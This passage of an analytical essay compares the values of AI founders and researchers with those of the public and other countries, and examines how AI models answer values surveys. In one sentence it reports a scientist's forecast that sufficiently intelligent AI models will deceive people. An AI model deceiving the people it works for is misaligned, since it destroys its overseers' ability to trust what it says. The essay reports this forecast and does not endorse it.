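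The AI Index's international data show that in 2025 people in China and Indonesia expressed much more optimism about AI than people in Japan did. Pew measured the gap between American experts and other Americans. The same experts might differ much less from the Chinese public.

### Published researchers and company leaders

Most of the people who answered these surveys do not run the leading AI companies. About 210 people in Pew's sample (21%) worked for companies, and they included speakers at business fairs as well as people who build AI models. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 78% of the AI researchers worked in universities, and 42% of those who gave their academic rank were doctoral students. Only five people said they held managerial positions in industry. Dreksler and colleagues recommend a separate survey of the people developing the most advanced systems.

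Company staff in Pew's survey were more optimistic than university staff and trusted companies more. Executives may be even further from the public on AI's expected benefits, given how much they stand to gain, but this may not be true of its dangers. By October 2026, leaders of companies building the most advanced AI were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, according to an AP report published by Fortune. On the pace of development, these leaders may be closer to the public than the average conference speaker was in 2024.

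The public doesn't seem to regard AI executives who ask for a slowdown as allies. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People can support a slowdown and still doubt these executives' motives.

Leaders also disagree with one another on questions where the average researcher and the average American hold similar views. Dreksler and colleagues found almost no gap between the two groups on whether society should protect the welfare of an AI with subjective experience. Anthropic has begun to assess whether its models' welfare might matter, while Microsoft's head of AI has called research on the subject "premature, and frankly dangerous".

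## How unusual Western technology elites are by world standards

Most comparisons so far have been between technologists and other people in the same country or region. But Americans and Europeans are a small part of humanity, and their values may not be typical of it.

### How narrow psychology's evidence is

*The Weirdest People in the World* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2009), which introduced the label WEIRD, makes the best-known argument that Westerners are unusual. It begins by showing how few kinds of people psychologists study. In the leading journals of six branches of psychology between 2003 and 2007, 68% of subjects came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialized countries, which had 12% of the world's population. An American was about 300 times as likely to take part in one of these studies as a person outside the West. In the leading journal of social psychology,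 67% of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates taking psychology courses.

This would matter little if people were much the same everywhere, or if Westerners were near the middle of the human range. To find out, Henrich and colleagues reviewed experiments that allowed four comparisons, each narrower than the one before:

- people in industrialized societies with people in small-scale societies, such as groups of foragers
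- Westerners with people in other industrialized societies
- Americans with other Westerners
- university-educated Americans with other Americans

They found substantial differences between populations in areas as varied as vision, fairness and moral reasoning, with WEIRD people frequently at one extreme.

A striking example of how populations differ is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. In the 1960s, researchers tested people in 16 societies, 14 of them small-scale, by lengthening the line that looks shorter until each person judged the two equal. American undergraduates needed that line to be about a fifth longer than the other, a bigger difference than in any other group. The San foragers of the Kalahari showed no measurable illusion.

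Another example is the Ultimatum Game, in which one player offers a second player a share of some real money. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. In industrialized countries, where most of the players were students, players typically offered 40% to 50% and often refused offers below about 30%. By the mid-1990s some researchers took this pattern as evidence of motives that evolved in all humans. But Henrich and colleagues list fairness among the areas in which populations differ, so students' behaviour was a poor basis for that conclusion.

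Neither example is about values in the sense used here. Henrich and colleagues deliberately left personal values out of their review because researchers already expected those to vary between people and societies, and they wanted to test things that psychologists had assumed to be universal. The WEIRD findings are only a reason to suspect that Western values are unusual, although people often cite them as proof. The evidence has to come from surveys of values.

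### What critics say about WEIRD

The journal that published *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010) followed the 23-page article with more than 50 pages of discussion, and the argument has continued. *Is visual perception WEIRD?* (Amir and Firestone, 2025) disputes the usual explanation of the Müller-Lyer results, that people who grow up among straight walls and square corners learn to see lines as the edges of buildings. The illusion still works with curved lines, or with dots and no lines at all, according to Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart*. This is good evidence against that explanation but weaker evidence against the differences between societies, which could have another cause. Still, the most famous WEIRD finding is clearly less secure than it used to look.

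Other critics object to the label. Ghai argues in *It’s time to reimagine sample diversity and retire the WEIRD dichotomy* that the world does not divide neatly into WEIRD and non-WEIRD people. A software engineer in Lagos and a forager in the Kalahari would both count as non-WEIRD, though the engineer may have more in common with a colleague in Seattle. The Association for Psychological Science adds that comparing WEIRD with non-WEIRD samples can mislead if researchers ignore the variation within each country. Henrich and colleagues partly anticipated these objections when they warned readers not to treat their four comparisons as points on a single scale and said they expected a full count to find many similarities between societies. But the acronym still encourages readers to overlook differences within each group, such as those between Americans and Swedes.

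In *There Is Nothing WEIRD About Basic Research*, Sherman (2024) defends convenience samples, such as students, as critical to psychological science. That is reasonable for an experiment on how a mental process works, but much less so for a claim about how common a value is, because the result depends on who answers.

Large projects that repeated psychological experiments in many places found little evidence that culture affected the results. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* attributes this partly to the projects' methods. One project, Many Labs 2, relied heavily on American participants, which made differences between cultures harder to detect. The paper also replaces the division into WEIRD and non-WEIRD with a measure of how culturally distant each country is from the United States.

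### Measuring the distance between cultures

That measure comes from Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*. They borrowed it from biologists, who use it to describe how far two populations differ in their genes, and applied it to survey answers:

cultural distance = variance between the groups / total variance

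Suppose 40% of people in one country and 60% in another agree with a statement, and the samples are the same size. Overall agreement is 50%, and each country differs from it by 0.1, so the variance between the countries is 0.1², or 0.01. The total variance of a yes-or-no answer is the share who agree times the share who don't, or 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The distance between the countries is the ratio of these two variances, 0.01 / 0.25 = 0.04. It would be 0 if the same share agreed in both countries, and 1 if everyone agreed in one and no one did in the other.

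Muthukrishna and colleagues averaged this figure over many questions from the World Values Survey, which asks nationally representative samples about topics such as religion, family, politics and work. They used answers from 170,247 people in 80 countries, collected between 2005 and 2014. They counted only whether each answer was positive, negative or in the middle, because people in some countries choose "strongly agree" more readily than people in others. Ignoring the strength of answers removes this false source of distance but also hides real differences in how strongly people hold a view.

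| Country | Distance from the United States | Distance from China |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.026 | 0.135 |
| Australia | 0.035 | 0.131 |
| Great Britain | 0.046 | 0.172 |
| Brazil | 0.072 | 0.159 |
| Germany | 0.080 | 0.114 |
| India | 0.093 | 0.106 |
| Japan | 0.115 | 0.118 |
| Sweden | 0.115 | 0.186 |
| Norway | 0.124 | 0.206 |
| Nigeria | 0.130 | 0.222 |
| China | 0.150 | – |
| Indonesia | 0.178 | 0.167 |
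| Egypt | 0.234 | 0.186 |

All the distances are below 0.3. A distance of 0.150 between the United States and China means that about 15% of the variation in answers is between the two countries and 85% is among people within them. Knowing that someone is American or Chinese therefore helps only a little in predicting their answer to a typical question.

The table also supports critics who object to treating WEIRD countries as a block. Norway is culturally further from the United States than India or Japan is. Two countries at similar distances from the United States also need not resemble each other. Sweden and Colombia are 0.115 and 0.102 from the United States, but 0.261 from each other.

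Americans are not extreme by this measure either. Of the 78 other countries, 61 are closer to the United States than to China, 14 are closer to China, and three are tied. This is probably partly because Americans disagree with one another a lot. Disagreement within a country raises the total variance, which lowers that country's measured distance from all others. But Muthukrishna and colleagues found that a country's distance from the United States predicts its scores on many standard psychological measures, such as individualism, while its distance from China predicts far fewer. They offer two explanations, which could both be true. WEIRD societies may really be psychological outliers, or Western psychologists may have chosen to measure the traits on which other people seemed strange to them.

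The distances don't depend much on the choice of questions. When Muthukrishna and colleagues randomly discarded half of them, the distances from the United States typically changed by about 0.013. Liew, Hamamura and Uchida (2025), in *Machine Learning Culture*, reproduced the earlier results by training software to identify people's countries from their answers.

### From nations to founders

The WEIRD argument holds that Westerners are unusual by world standards, Americans are unusual among Westerners, and graduates are unusual among Americans. The evidence for it doesn't establish that the founders of AI companies are more unusual still, though they may be on some values.

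The national data describe whole populations, in which founders are too rare to affect any average. Regions of the United States are only 0.01 apart on average, compared with 0.05 for regions of China, 0.09 within the European Union and 0.11 for regions of India. Living on the West Coast therefore can't make a founder very different from other Americans, but being rich, highly educated or in charge of a company might. Muthukrishna and colleagues' method could measure differences between social classes, but they left that to future research.

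Evidence about students is only slightly more relevant. Most AI researchers have been students at selective universities, but Henrich and colleagues' fourth comparison is between educated Americans and other Americans, so it doesn't show that company founders differ from other graduates in the same direction.

Many people in American AI companies grew up outside the United States. Elon Musk is from South Africa, and Sundar Pichai and Satya Nadella, who rose to run Google and Microsoft, are from India. Citizenship is therefore a poor guide to the culture that shaped them. Birthplace isn't reliable either, because people who move across the world to join a technology company are unlikely to be typical of the place they left. Immigration could make AI elites more varied than Americans as a whole, or it could select people from many countries who already thought alike.

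The direct way to settle the matter would be to give founders the World Values Survey. Nobody appears to have done so.

### Two gaps on one scale

A rough comparison is still possible, because the distance formula works for any two groups that have answered the same question. The table below gives distances calculated from the 2017 survey of technology founders and the 2024 survey of AI researchers, with each pair of groups treated as equal in size. For child-rearing and growth, the figure for the public is the midpoint of the figures for Democrats and Republicans.

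| Answer | Technologists | Americans | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers qualities such as independence and curiosity to obedience and good manners in a child | Founders, 88% | Public, about 43% | 0.22 |
| Chooses the lowest point on a scale of religiosity | AI researchers, 61% | Public, 33% | 0.08 |
| Puts living standards abroad ahead of American jobs | Founders, 44% | Democrats, under 20% | At least 0.07 |
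| Puts economic growth ahead of equal incomes | Founders, 80% | Public, about 59% | 0.05 |

The median country in Muthukrishna and colleagues' data is 0.109 from the United States. The gap between technologists and other Americans looks smaller than that on equality, religion and probably concern for foreigners. On equality, the gap is about as large as the average gap between Americans and the British. On obedience, it is twice the median distance and nearly as large as the average gap between Americans and Egyptians.

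Founders' views on social issues are a second exception. When a survey reports averages on a scale instead of percentages, and both groups have the same spread, the formula for distance becomes d² / (d² + 4), where d is the gap between the two averages in standard deviations. Founders' gaps of about 0.6 with Democrats and 1.5 with Republicans suggest a gap of about 1 with Americans as a whole, or a distance of about 0.2.

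These figures could easily mislead because the distances between countries are averages over many questions, including many on which everyone agrees, while the child-rearing questions produced one of the largest differences in the founder survey. Americans and Egyptians must differ by much more than 0.234 on some individual questions. Only a survey that asked founders and several national samples the same full set of questions could show which gap is larger overall.

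Low regard for obedience is one of the traits that set WEIRD societies apart, as Muthukrishna and colleagues note. Founders value obedience even less than ordinary Americans do, so they are further from most of the world. The same seems to be true of sexual morality, at least in comparison with China. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the World Values Survey answers of 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents. The Chinese respondents considered homosexuality, casual sex, abortion and divorce less justifiable than the Americans did. Founders are more liberal than the average American on gay rights and abortion, so they are presumably even further from the Chinese public.

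The United States is more religious and nationalist than other industrial democracies, according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026). An AI researcher with no religion would therefore be less unusual in other rich democracies than in the United States, but still unusual in Egypt or Nigeria. No such comparison is possible for how much founders want power over others, because they haven't answered the relevant questions.

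### Chinese founders and researchers

Everything above concerns Western elites, but Chinese companies build some of the strongest AI models, and the people who run them may differ from the Chinese public in quite different ways than Western elites differ from theirs. There seems to be no published survey of the values of Chinese technology founders, or any that compares Chinese AI researchers with the Chinese public.

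The nearest substitute is a 2024 survey of about 1,000 students at Tsinghua and Peking, China's two most prestigious universities. The Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* reports that they leaned against a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems. Some of these students may go on to lead AI companies, but their answers show only their attitude toward a policy, and the survey did not include the wider Chinese public.

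Public statements come from more senior people. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects warnings from prominent scientists, including Andrew Yao, who expects sufficiently intelligent models to deceive people, and Yi Zeng, who told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. MIRI campaigns for strict limits on AI and was looking for encouraging examples, so the collection can't show how common these views are. The warnings are also mostly forecasts, so they reveal little about the scientists' values.

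### How AI models answer questions about values

People have given the World Values Survey to AI models much more often than to the people who make them. *AI Worldviews* (Tunguz, 2026), an investor's summary of a test by The Economist, describes how 25 models answered it. The Economist placed the models on a well-known map of the world's cultures with two axes. One runs from traditional values (religion, deference to authority and national pride) to secular ones. The other runs from survival values (security and conformity) to self-expression (autonomy, tolerance and taking part in public life).

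Most of the models were on the self-expression side, and many were in the secular, self-expressive corner, far from the populations of most countries. They also varied widely, and their makers' nationalities did not explain their positions. GPT-4o, from OpenAI in San Francisco, and DeepSeek R1, from a company in Hangzhou, China, gave almost the same answers. So did one of Google's Gemini models and one of Alibaba's Qwen models. But DeepSeek R1 and the later DeepSeek V4 Flash were at opposite ends of the traditional-secular axis. Grok, from one of Elon Musk's companies, was on its own on the traditional side.

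A position on this map is harder to interpret for a model than for a country. Researchers usually calculate it from ten indicators, listed in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026), including whether respondents are happy, whether they sign petitions and how proud they are of their nationality. A model has no nationality and has signed no petitions, so it can only answer some of the questions by imitating what a person might say.

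An earlier study, "Which Humans?", gave World Values Survey questions to an AI model and found that its answers were closest to those of Western societies (recounted in MacAndrew, 2026, *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?*). Nearly all such early tests used American models, so they couldn't distinguish the influence of American companies from other influences, such as English-language training text.

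Haslett and colleagues compared ten American models with ten Chinese ones, using a questionnaire about moral concerns and 19 World Values Survey questions on whether actions such as divorce or euthanasia are justifiable. They put each question to each model 20 times, then measured how closely the pattern of the model's answers matched each human respondent's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

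All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, the average match was about 0.30 higher with Americans than with Chinese respondents, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for models from Chinese companies. Asking the questions in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, made little difference. Answers on homosexuality, casual sex, corporal punishment and claiming government benefits without being entitled to them contributed most to the gap.

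The moral questionnaire is a less clear benchmark. Chinese respondents' average answers matched individual Americans slightly better than they matched individual Chinese people, so a model could look somewhat American on this measure just by giving average Chinese answers. But Haslett and colleagues checked this and found that every model's answers leaned towards the Americans substantially more than the Chinese averages did.

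### Whether makers' values pass into their products

The Economist's results suggest that models don't simply absorb the values of the people who made them. If they did, Chinese models should resemble Chinese people, or at least Chinese founders, and two models from one company should resemble each other. But Chinese models gave fairly American answers to questions about private morality, even though the Chinese government requires models to embody socialist values. Two DeepSeek releases also fell at opposite ends of a values scale, and the company's managers are unlikely to have changed their own values that much between them.

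The text that models learn from is a more likely source of the similarity. About half of the web text in Common Crawl, a collection that developers often use for training, is in English. Haslett and colleagues also suggest that some Chinese developers trained their models on the output of American ones, as OpenAI has alleged of DeepSeek. They add that training any model to be harmless may push it towards a concern for avoiding harm, which Americans express more strongly than Chinese respondents do. The researchers present these as guesses because companies keep the details of their training secret. Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) likewise say in *Amazing, They All Lean Left* that it is unclear why most commercial models give liberal answers.

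A model's makers still appear to influence its output on some subjects. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, then asked each model, in a new conversation, how favourable its description was. They avoided questionnaires because small changes in wording can change models' answers. American models working in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably, while Chinese models working in Chinese described Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably.

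These results are compatible with those of Haslett and colleagues. A government that cares how a chatbot describes its opponents may care much less whether the chatbot's answers condone casual sex. Buyl and colleagues compared regions, which differ in their laws and press as well as in who runs their companies. Despite the paper's title, they did not measure any creator's ideology. Their comparison among American models is better evidence for the influence of makers, because those companies work under the same national laws and in the same main language. They found that these models differed on progressive values in ways that matched popular beliefs about the companies. Grok's position in The Economist's test would also fit, but it is evidence from only one company, Musk's.

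Training after the first stage is the most obvious way for a company to change its model's answers. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that successive GPT, Qwen and Llama models gave increasingly consistent answers about values, and that alignment training redirected those values instead of only making them more uniform. This could explain how two DeepSeek models ended up so far apart. It also means that the people who direct the training influence the model's values, though their choices need not reflect their own. Anthropic drew some of Claude's principles from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, as Tunguz points out, and a company might choose such a document because it is widely accepted, whatever its founders believe.

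Company choices can also make models from different countries alike. The Smith School of Business' *The Culture Clash with AI Bots* reports that in tests in early 2025, Claude, DeepSeek and the French model Mistral all put unusual weight on following rules, while other models favoured independent thought. Founders strongly prefer independence to obedience, at least in children, but a company may want obedience in a product that has to follow its customers' instructions.

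The resemblance between secular, socially liberal technologists and secular, self-expressive models is therefore weak evidence that one caused the other. Both may partly reflect the same educated, English-speaking culture, which supplies much of the training text and many of the engineers. Researchers could test the two explanations by giving the same questionnaire to the staff of several AI companies and to their models, then checking whether each model's answers are closer to those of its own company's staff than to those of other companies' staff.

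## Why the groups differ and what group averages say about a few leaders

Technology founders and AI researchers are mostly men and mostly graduates, and founders are far richer than most people. So some of the gaps between their values and the public's would exist even if working in technology were unrelated to values.

### Composition effects

Suppose that 70% of men and 40% of women support some proposal. If the public is half men and half women, 55% of it supports the proposal. In an elite that is 80% male, 78% support it, which makes a gap of 23 points. To see how much of this comes from the surplus of men, imagine an elite with the same mix of men and women but the opinions of ordinary men and women:

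0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40 = 64

That elite would be 9 points above the public, so composition accounts for 9 of the 23 points. The other 14 could arise, for example, if 84% of the elite's men and 54% of its women supported the proposal, each 14 points higher than in the public.

Another method is to estimate how an elite with equal numbers of men and women would answer. Here both methods give 9 points, because men and women are 30 points apart in both groups. With real data, the two methods rarely agree so closely. Men and women among Pew's AI experts disagree about AI much more than men and women in the public do, so sex explains about 2 points of the 39-point gap in optimism by the first method and about 7 by the second.

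Researchers usually adjust for several traits at once, and they must judge which ones to include. Adjusting for sex is fairly uncontroversial, but income is harder to defend. Founding a company may change people partly by making them rich, in which case adjusting for income would hide a real effect of being a founder.

A group that differs from the public only because of its composition is still unrepresentative. If 60% of men and 36% of women supported a proposal, it would lose a public vote with 48% but win with 55% among an elite that is 80% male, even though the men in that elite had the same views as other men. Knowing the cause might suggest a remedy, such as recruiting more women, but it doesn't change the result of the vote.

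### Political elites and the public

In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer argues that political scientists exaggerate how differently elites make decisions, and that many of the gaps between elite and public attitudes come from the makeup of the two groups rather than elites' expertise. Part of the evidence is 162 comparisons from experiments on both political elites (such as politicians, civil servants and military officers) and ordinary people. Each experiment randomly varied what participants read or heard and measured how their answers changed. The elites reacted significantly differently from the public in only 19 comparisons (12%), after correction for the number of tests.

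Similar reactions don't imply similar opinions. If news raised support for an air strike from 40% to 50% among the public and from 70% to 80% among officials, a comparison of their reactions would show no difference.

There is also some doubt about how similar the reactions were. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, found that the result survived many checks, but that few of the experiments had much effect on either group. Only 28 of the treatments had a significant effect on the public, and elites reacted differently to 43% of those. Of the 30 that had a significant effect on elites, the public reacted differently to 63%. These percentages are probably too high, because picking out the experiments with a clear effect on one group favours those in which chance exaggerated that effect, especially when the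 elite samples are small. The true share of treatments to which the two groups react differently is probably above 12%, but these experiments can't show by how much.

Kertzer's other evidence, which is closer to the subject of values, comes from 1,504 foreign policy questions that both foreign policy leaders and the American public answered in surveys between 1975 and 2018. Across questions, the correlation between the two groups' answers ranged from 0.38 to 0.80, depending on the year, and from 0.76 to 0.90 after adjustment for demographics. A good deal of the disagreement therefore came from the demographic makeup of foreign policy leaders.

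The views of leaders and the public can be highly correlated even when the gap between them is large. If leaders were 20 points more favourable than the public on every question, the correlation would be a perfect 1, because correlation measures whether the two groups find the same proposals more and less attractive.

Demographic composition also explains much less of the gap on some subjects. Weakliem (2023) found that elites have long rated controlling illegal immigration as less important than the public does, and that demographic differences account for only a small part of this gap. Among the founders surveyed in 2017, demographics explained much of the gap on globalism but little of the gap on regulation. Demographics likely explain some gaps better than others among AI leaders too, so checking each value separately is better than relying on a general rule about elites.

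### Rich people in general

Wealth is the most obvious thing that founders share with other economic elites. *Democracy and the Policy Preferences of Wealthy Americans* (Page, Bartels and Seawright, 2013) reports on a pilot survey of 104 wealthy people in the Chicago area. They considered the federal debt the country's most important problem and wanted to cut spending on many programmes, including health care and social security, according to The Monkey Cage's *The Very Rich are Different From You and Me* (2013). The Society Pages reports that a large majority opposed redistributing wealth through heavy taxes on the rich, while 52% of all Americans favoured it.

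The sample of 104 people has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and everyone in it lived around one city. In *The 1% aren’t like the rest of us*, Page and Bartels (2013) called for a larger national study that would also compare wealthy people from different industries.

The technology founders of 2017 look very different from the wealthy Chicagoans. Most of the founders supported taxes on high incomes and more spending on the poor. In a preliminary survey, Broockman and colleagues asked founders to pick the three policy areas that mattered most to them. They chose areas such as education, the environment, infrastructure and health care even more often than the public did, and they chose taxes, if anything, less often.

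Question wording probably explains some of the contrast, because "redistribute" and "heavy taxes" draw more opposition than a question about raising money from high incomes. But founders also differed from millionaires in the public sample, who answered the same questions. The differences on redistribution and regulation held even among founders who were millionaires, so wealth alone can't explain the founders' combination of views.

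### What the rich consider fair

People's opinions about taxes depend on both their sense of fairness and what they expect the taxes to do. Economists try to isolate the sense of fairness by having people divide real money. Fisman and colleagues (2015) had participants split sums between themselves and someone else to see whether they would rather raise the total or even out the shares. About 79.8% of Yale Law School students leaned towards the larger total, compared with 49.8% of a broader group of Americans, according to Yale Daily News' *Are the elite fundamentally different from other Americans*. Undergraduates at Berkeley, another selective university, were in between, favouring the larger total by roughly three to two, Boston University reports.

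This result is now doubtful. Nax and colleagues point out in *Are elites really less fair-minded?* (2021) that the elite students had played interactive versions of the game, while the other Americans had played a standard one. When the researchers used the standard version for everyone, they found no significant class differences.

Later experiments use the same rules for everyone and remove self-interest by asking each participant to divide money between two strangers. Cohn, Jessen and colleagues (2023), in *Wealthy Americans and redistribution*, did this with Americans in the top 5% by income or wealth and with a sample of the other 95%. Two workers had done the same task for unequal pay, and the participant could move money from the better-paid worker to the other. The rich left more inequality in place than the others did. An earlier draft, *Why do the rich oppose redistribution?* (2019),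 with 465 rich participants and 417 others, reports that the difference between the groups was largest when luck alone decided which worker earned more.

The draft also tests several other explanations for why the rich want less redistribution. Their belief that hard work brings success was no stronger than other people's, their opinion of the government was no worse, and they gave a larger share of their income to charity. Their choices in the experiment explained more of the gap in attitudes to redistribution, which shrank by up to 45% after allowing for those choices. This is unusually good evidence that a disagreement over policy comes partly from a difference in values.

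*Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (Preuss, Reyes and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 271 business students at Cornell, an elite American university. The winner of each pair of workers started with $6 and the loser with nothing. The researchers measured the inequality that remained after the students' decisions on a scale from 0 (equal shares) to 1 (the winner keeps everything). The comparison figures for Americans in general come from four pooled representative samples.

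| How the winner was decided | Business students | Americans in general |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Performance | 0.61 | 0.57 |

A lucky winner would keep about $4.29 of the $6 under the students' average decision and $3.87 under the public's. A winner who had performed better would keep $4.83 under the students' and $4.71 under the public's, so the two groups nearly agree about rewarding merit. The students also cared much more about waste. When the loser gained only 50 cents for each dollar taken from a lucky winner, the inequality the students left in place rose by 0.21, whereas studies of Americans in general usually find almost no response to this kind of loss.

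Not every study finds a divide between rich and poor. Brunetti, Grimalda and Marino (2025) report that high-income and low-income participants made broadly similar decisions about redistribution, and that economic and political identity shaped the choices of both groups. Differences among the rich may therefore matter more than differences between rich and poor.

Cohn and colleagues found that self-made rich people were especially accepting of inequality, while those born rich had much the same sense of fairness as the public. Entrepreneurs and individual investors accounted for much of the gap. Nobody appears to have given the task to technology founders, but their preference for growth over equal incomes suggests that they would choose as other self-made rich people do. Founders differ more clearly from other rich people in their politics. In 2016 the top 5% were more likely than other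 voters to choose Donald Trump, while founders overwhelmingly backed Hillary Clinton. A founder could think it fair for winners to keep most of what they win and still want the state to provide generously for the poor.

### Drawn to the industry or changed by it

People in an industry can have unusual values because people with those values choose it, because they are more likely to succeed in it, or because the work changes what people value. Broockman and colleagues suggest, for instance, that people low in authoritarianism value curiosity and so may be both more attracted to technology and better at it.

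The self-made rich show how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. Getting rich may persuade people that large rewards are fair, or people who already think so may try harder to get rich. Evidence from the business students supports the second explanation, since the students accepted more inequality than the public before starting careers as executives. The Stanford computer scientists' views on redistribution and regulation also support it, though their views on unions do not. But students have already spent years in selective education, which could have changed their views too.

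The German panel study by Be'ery and colleagues is a stronger test because it follows people from before university into work. It compares technology workers with people who enter other high-status occupations. If the future technology workers already differ before university, they brought their values with them. To detect change, the study compares each person's answers with their own earlier ones, which removes the influence of anything constant about the person, such as family background. The abstract describes this design but gives no results.

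Recruiting different people would help a company narrow a gap in values if the industry mainly attracts people with unusual values, but it would help much less if the work gradually makes newcomers resemble their colleagues.

Studies of founders' personalities offer some support for selection. Zhao and Seibert (2006), in *The Big Five Personality Dimensions and Entrepreneurial Status*, combined earlier research comparing entrepreneurs with managers and found that entrepreneurs were more conscientious and open to experience, and less neurotic and agreeable. Each difference was small, and all the traits together correlated at 0.37 with being an entrepreneur, accounting for about 14% of the variation. Personality is fairly stable in adults, so these traits probably came before the business in many cases. However, personality traits are not values, and most entrepreneurs don't run anything like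 an AI company.

When selection is severe, a weak correlation can produce a large difference between groups. Suppose that desire for power has a correlation of only 0.2 with whatever gets people to the top of business, that both follow bell curves, and that one person in 10,000 gets there. The people at the top will be about 4 standard deviations above average in what it takes to succeed, and so about 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 standard deviations above average in desire for power. The correlation is invented, but the calculation shows why surveys of ordinary founders may understate how unusual the most successful ones are. On these assumptions, the group's average would still reveal little about any one person in it, because people at the top would differ from one another in desire for power almost as much as members of the public do.

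### What chance does to a small group

The average of a very small group will usually differ from the public's, however its members are chosen. If five people are drawn at random from a population, the typical distance between their average and the population's is

1 / √5 ≈ 0.45 standard deviations

This is nearly a medium-sized gap. Five citizens picked by lottery would therefore also be unrepresentative, though nobody could predict in which direction.

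Elite culture adds to this effect of chance. The last column below is for an elite whose average is 0.5 standard deviations from the public's and whose members vary as much as the public does. It shows the typical distance between the public's average and the average of n people drawn at random from that elite. The formula √(0.5² + 1/n) combines the two effects.

| People in the group | Drawn from the public | Drawn from the elite |
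|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

Individuals vary so much that it hardly matters whether a single leader comes from the elite or the public. In a group of 100, almost all of the distance from the public comes from the elite's culture. Individual variation and culture contribute equally in a group of four. With a smaller cultural gap of 0.25, they would contribute equally in a group of 16.

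Among the leading AI companies, seven co-founders share the decisive vote at Anthropic, and one man has it at SpaceX. A survey showing that technology founders as a group are close to the public on some value would give little evidence of where those eight people stand.

Members of real groups also tend to be more alike than people chosen at random, as the shared party loyalties of many co-founders suggest. If the members' values have a correlation of 0.3 with one another (an assumed figure), the average of five members varies as much as the average of about 2.3 people chosen independently. Adding more members of the same kind reduces this variation very little, since even a hundred would be equivalent to only about 3.3 independent people.

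People also hold many values, which makes it harder for a small group to be typical on all of them. Five random citizens have about a 74% chance of averaging within half a standard deviation of the public on any one value. For ten unrelated values, the chance of being that close on all ten would be 0.74^10, or about 5%. For 25 random citizens, that chance would be about 88%. Real values are related to one another, so the true figures would differ, but a group of five will very probably be unusual on at least one value.

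Enlarging the group that makes decisions therefore reduces the effect of chance but leaves the elite's culture in place. Recruiting from a wider pool changes that culture without reducing the effect of chance. Leaders could also set their own values aside and try to do what the public wants, but they may misjudge what that is. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports that in seven pairs of surveys between 2004 and 2024, American foreign policy elites systematically thought the public was more isolationist than it was.

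Typical values would not make a small group safe, either. Bram, of the University of Texas at Dallas, ran five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public, and found all three groups similarly willing to entrench their own party's power when they had the opportunity. Committed ideologues and people who saw their opponents as especially threatening were the most willing. A few ordinary citizens in control of advanced AI might be as reluctant to give up that control as a few founders would be.
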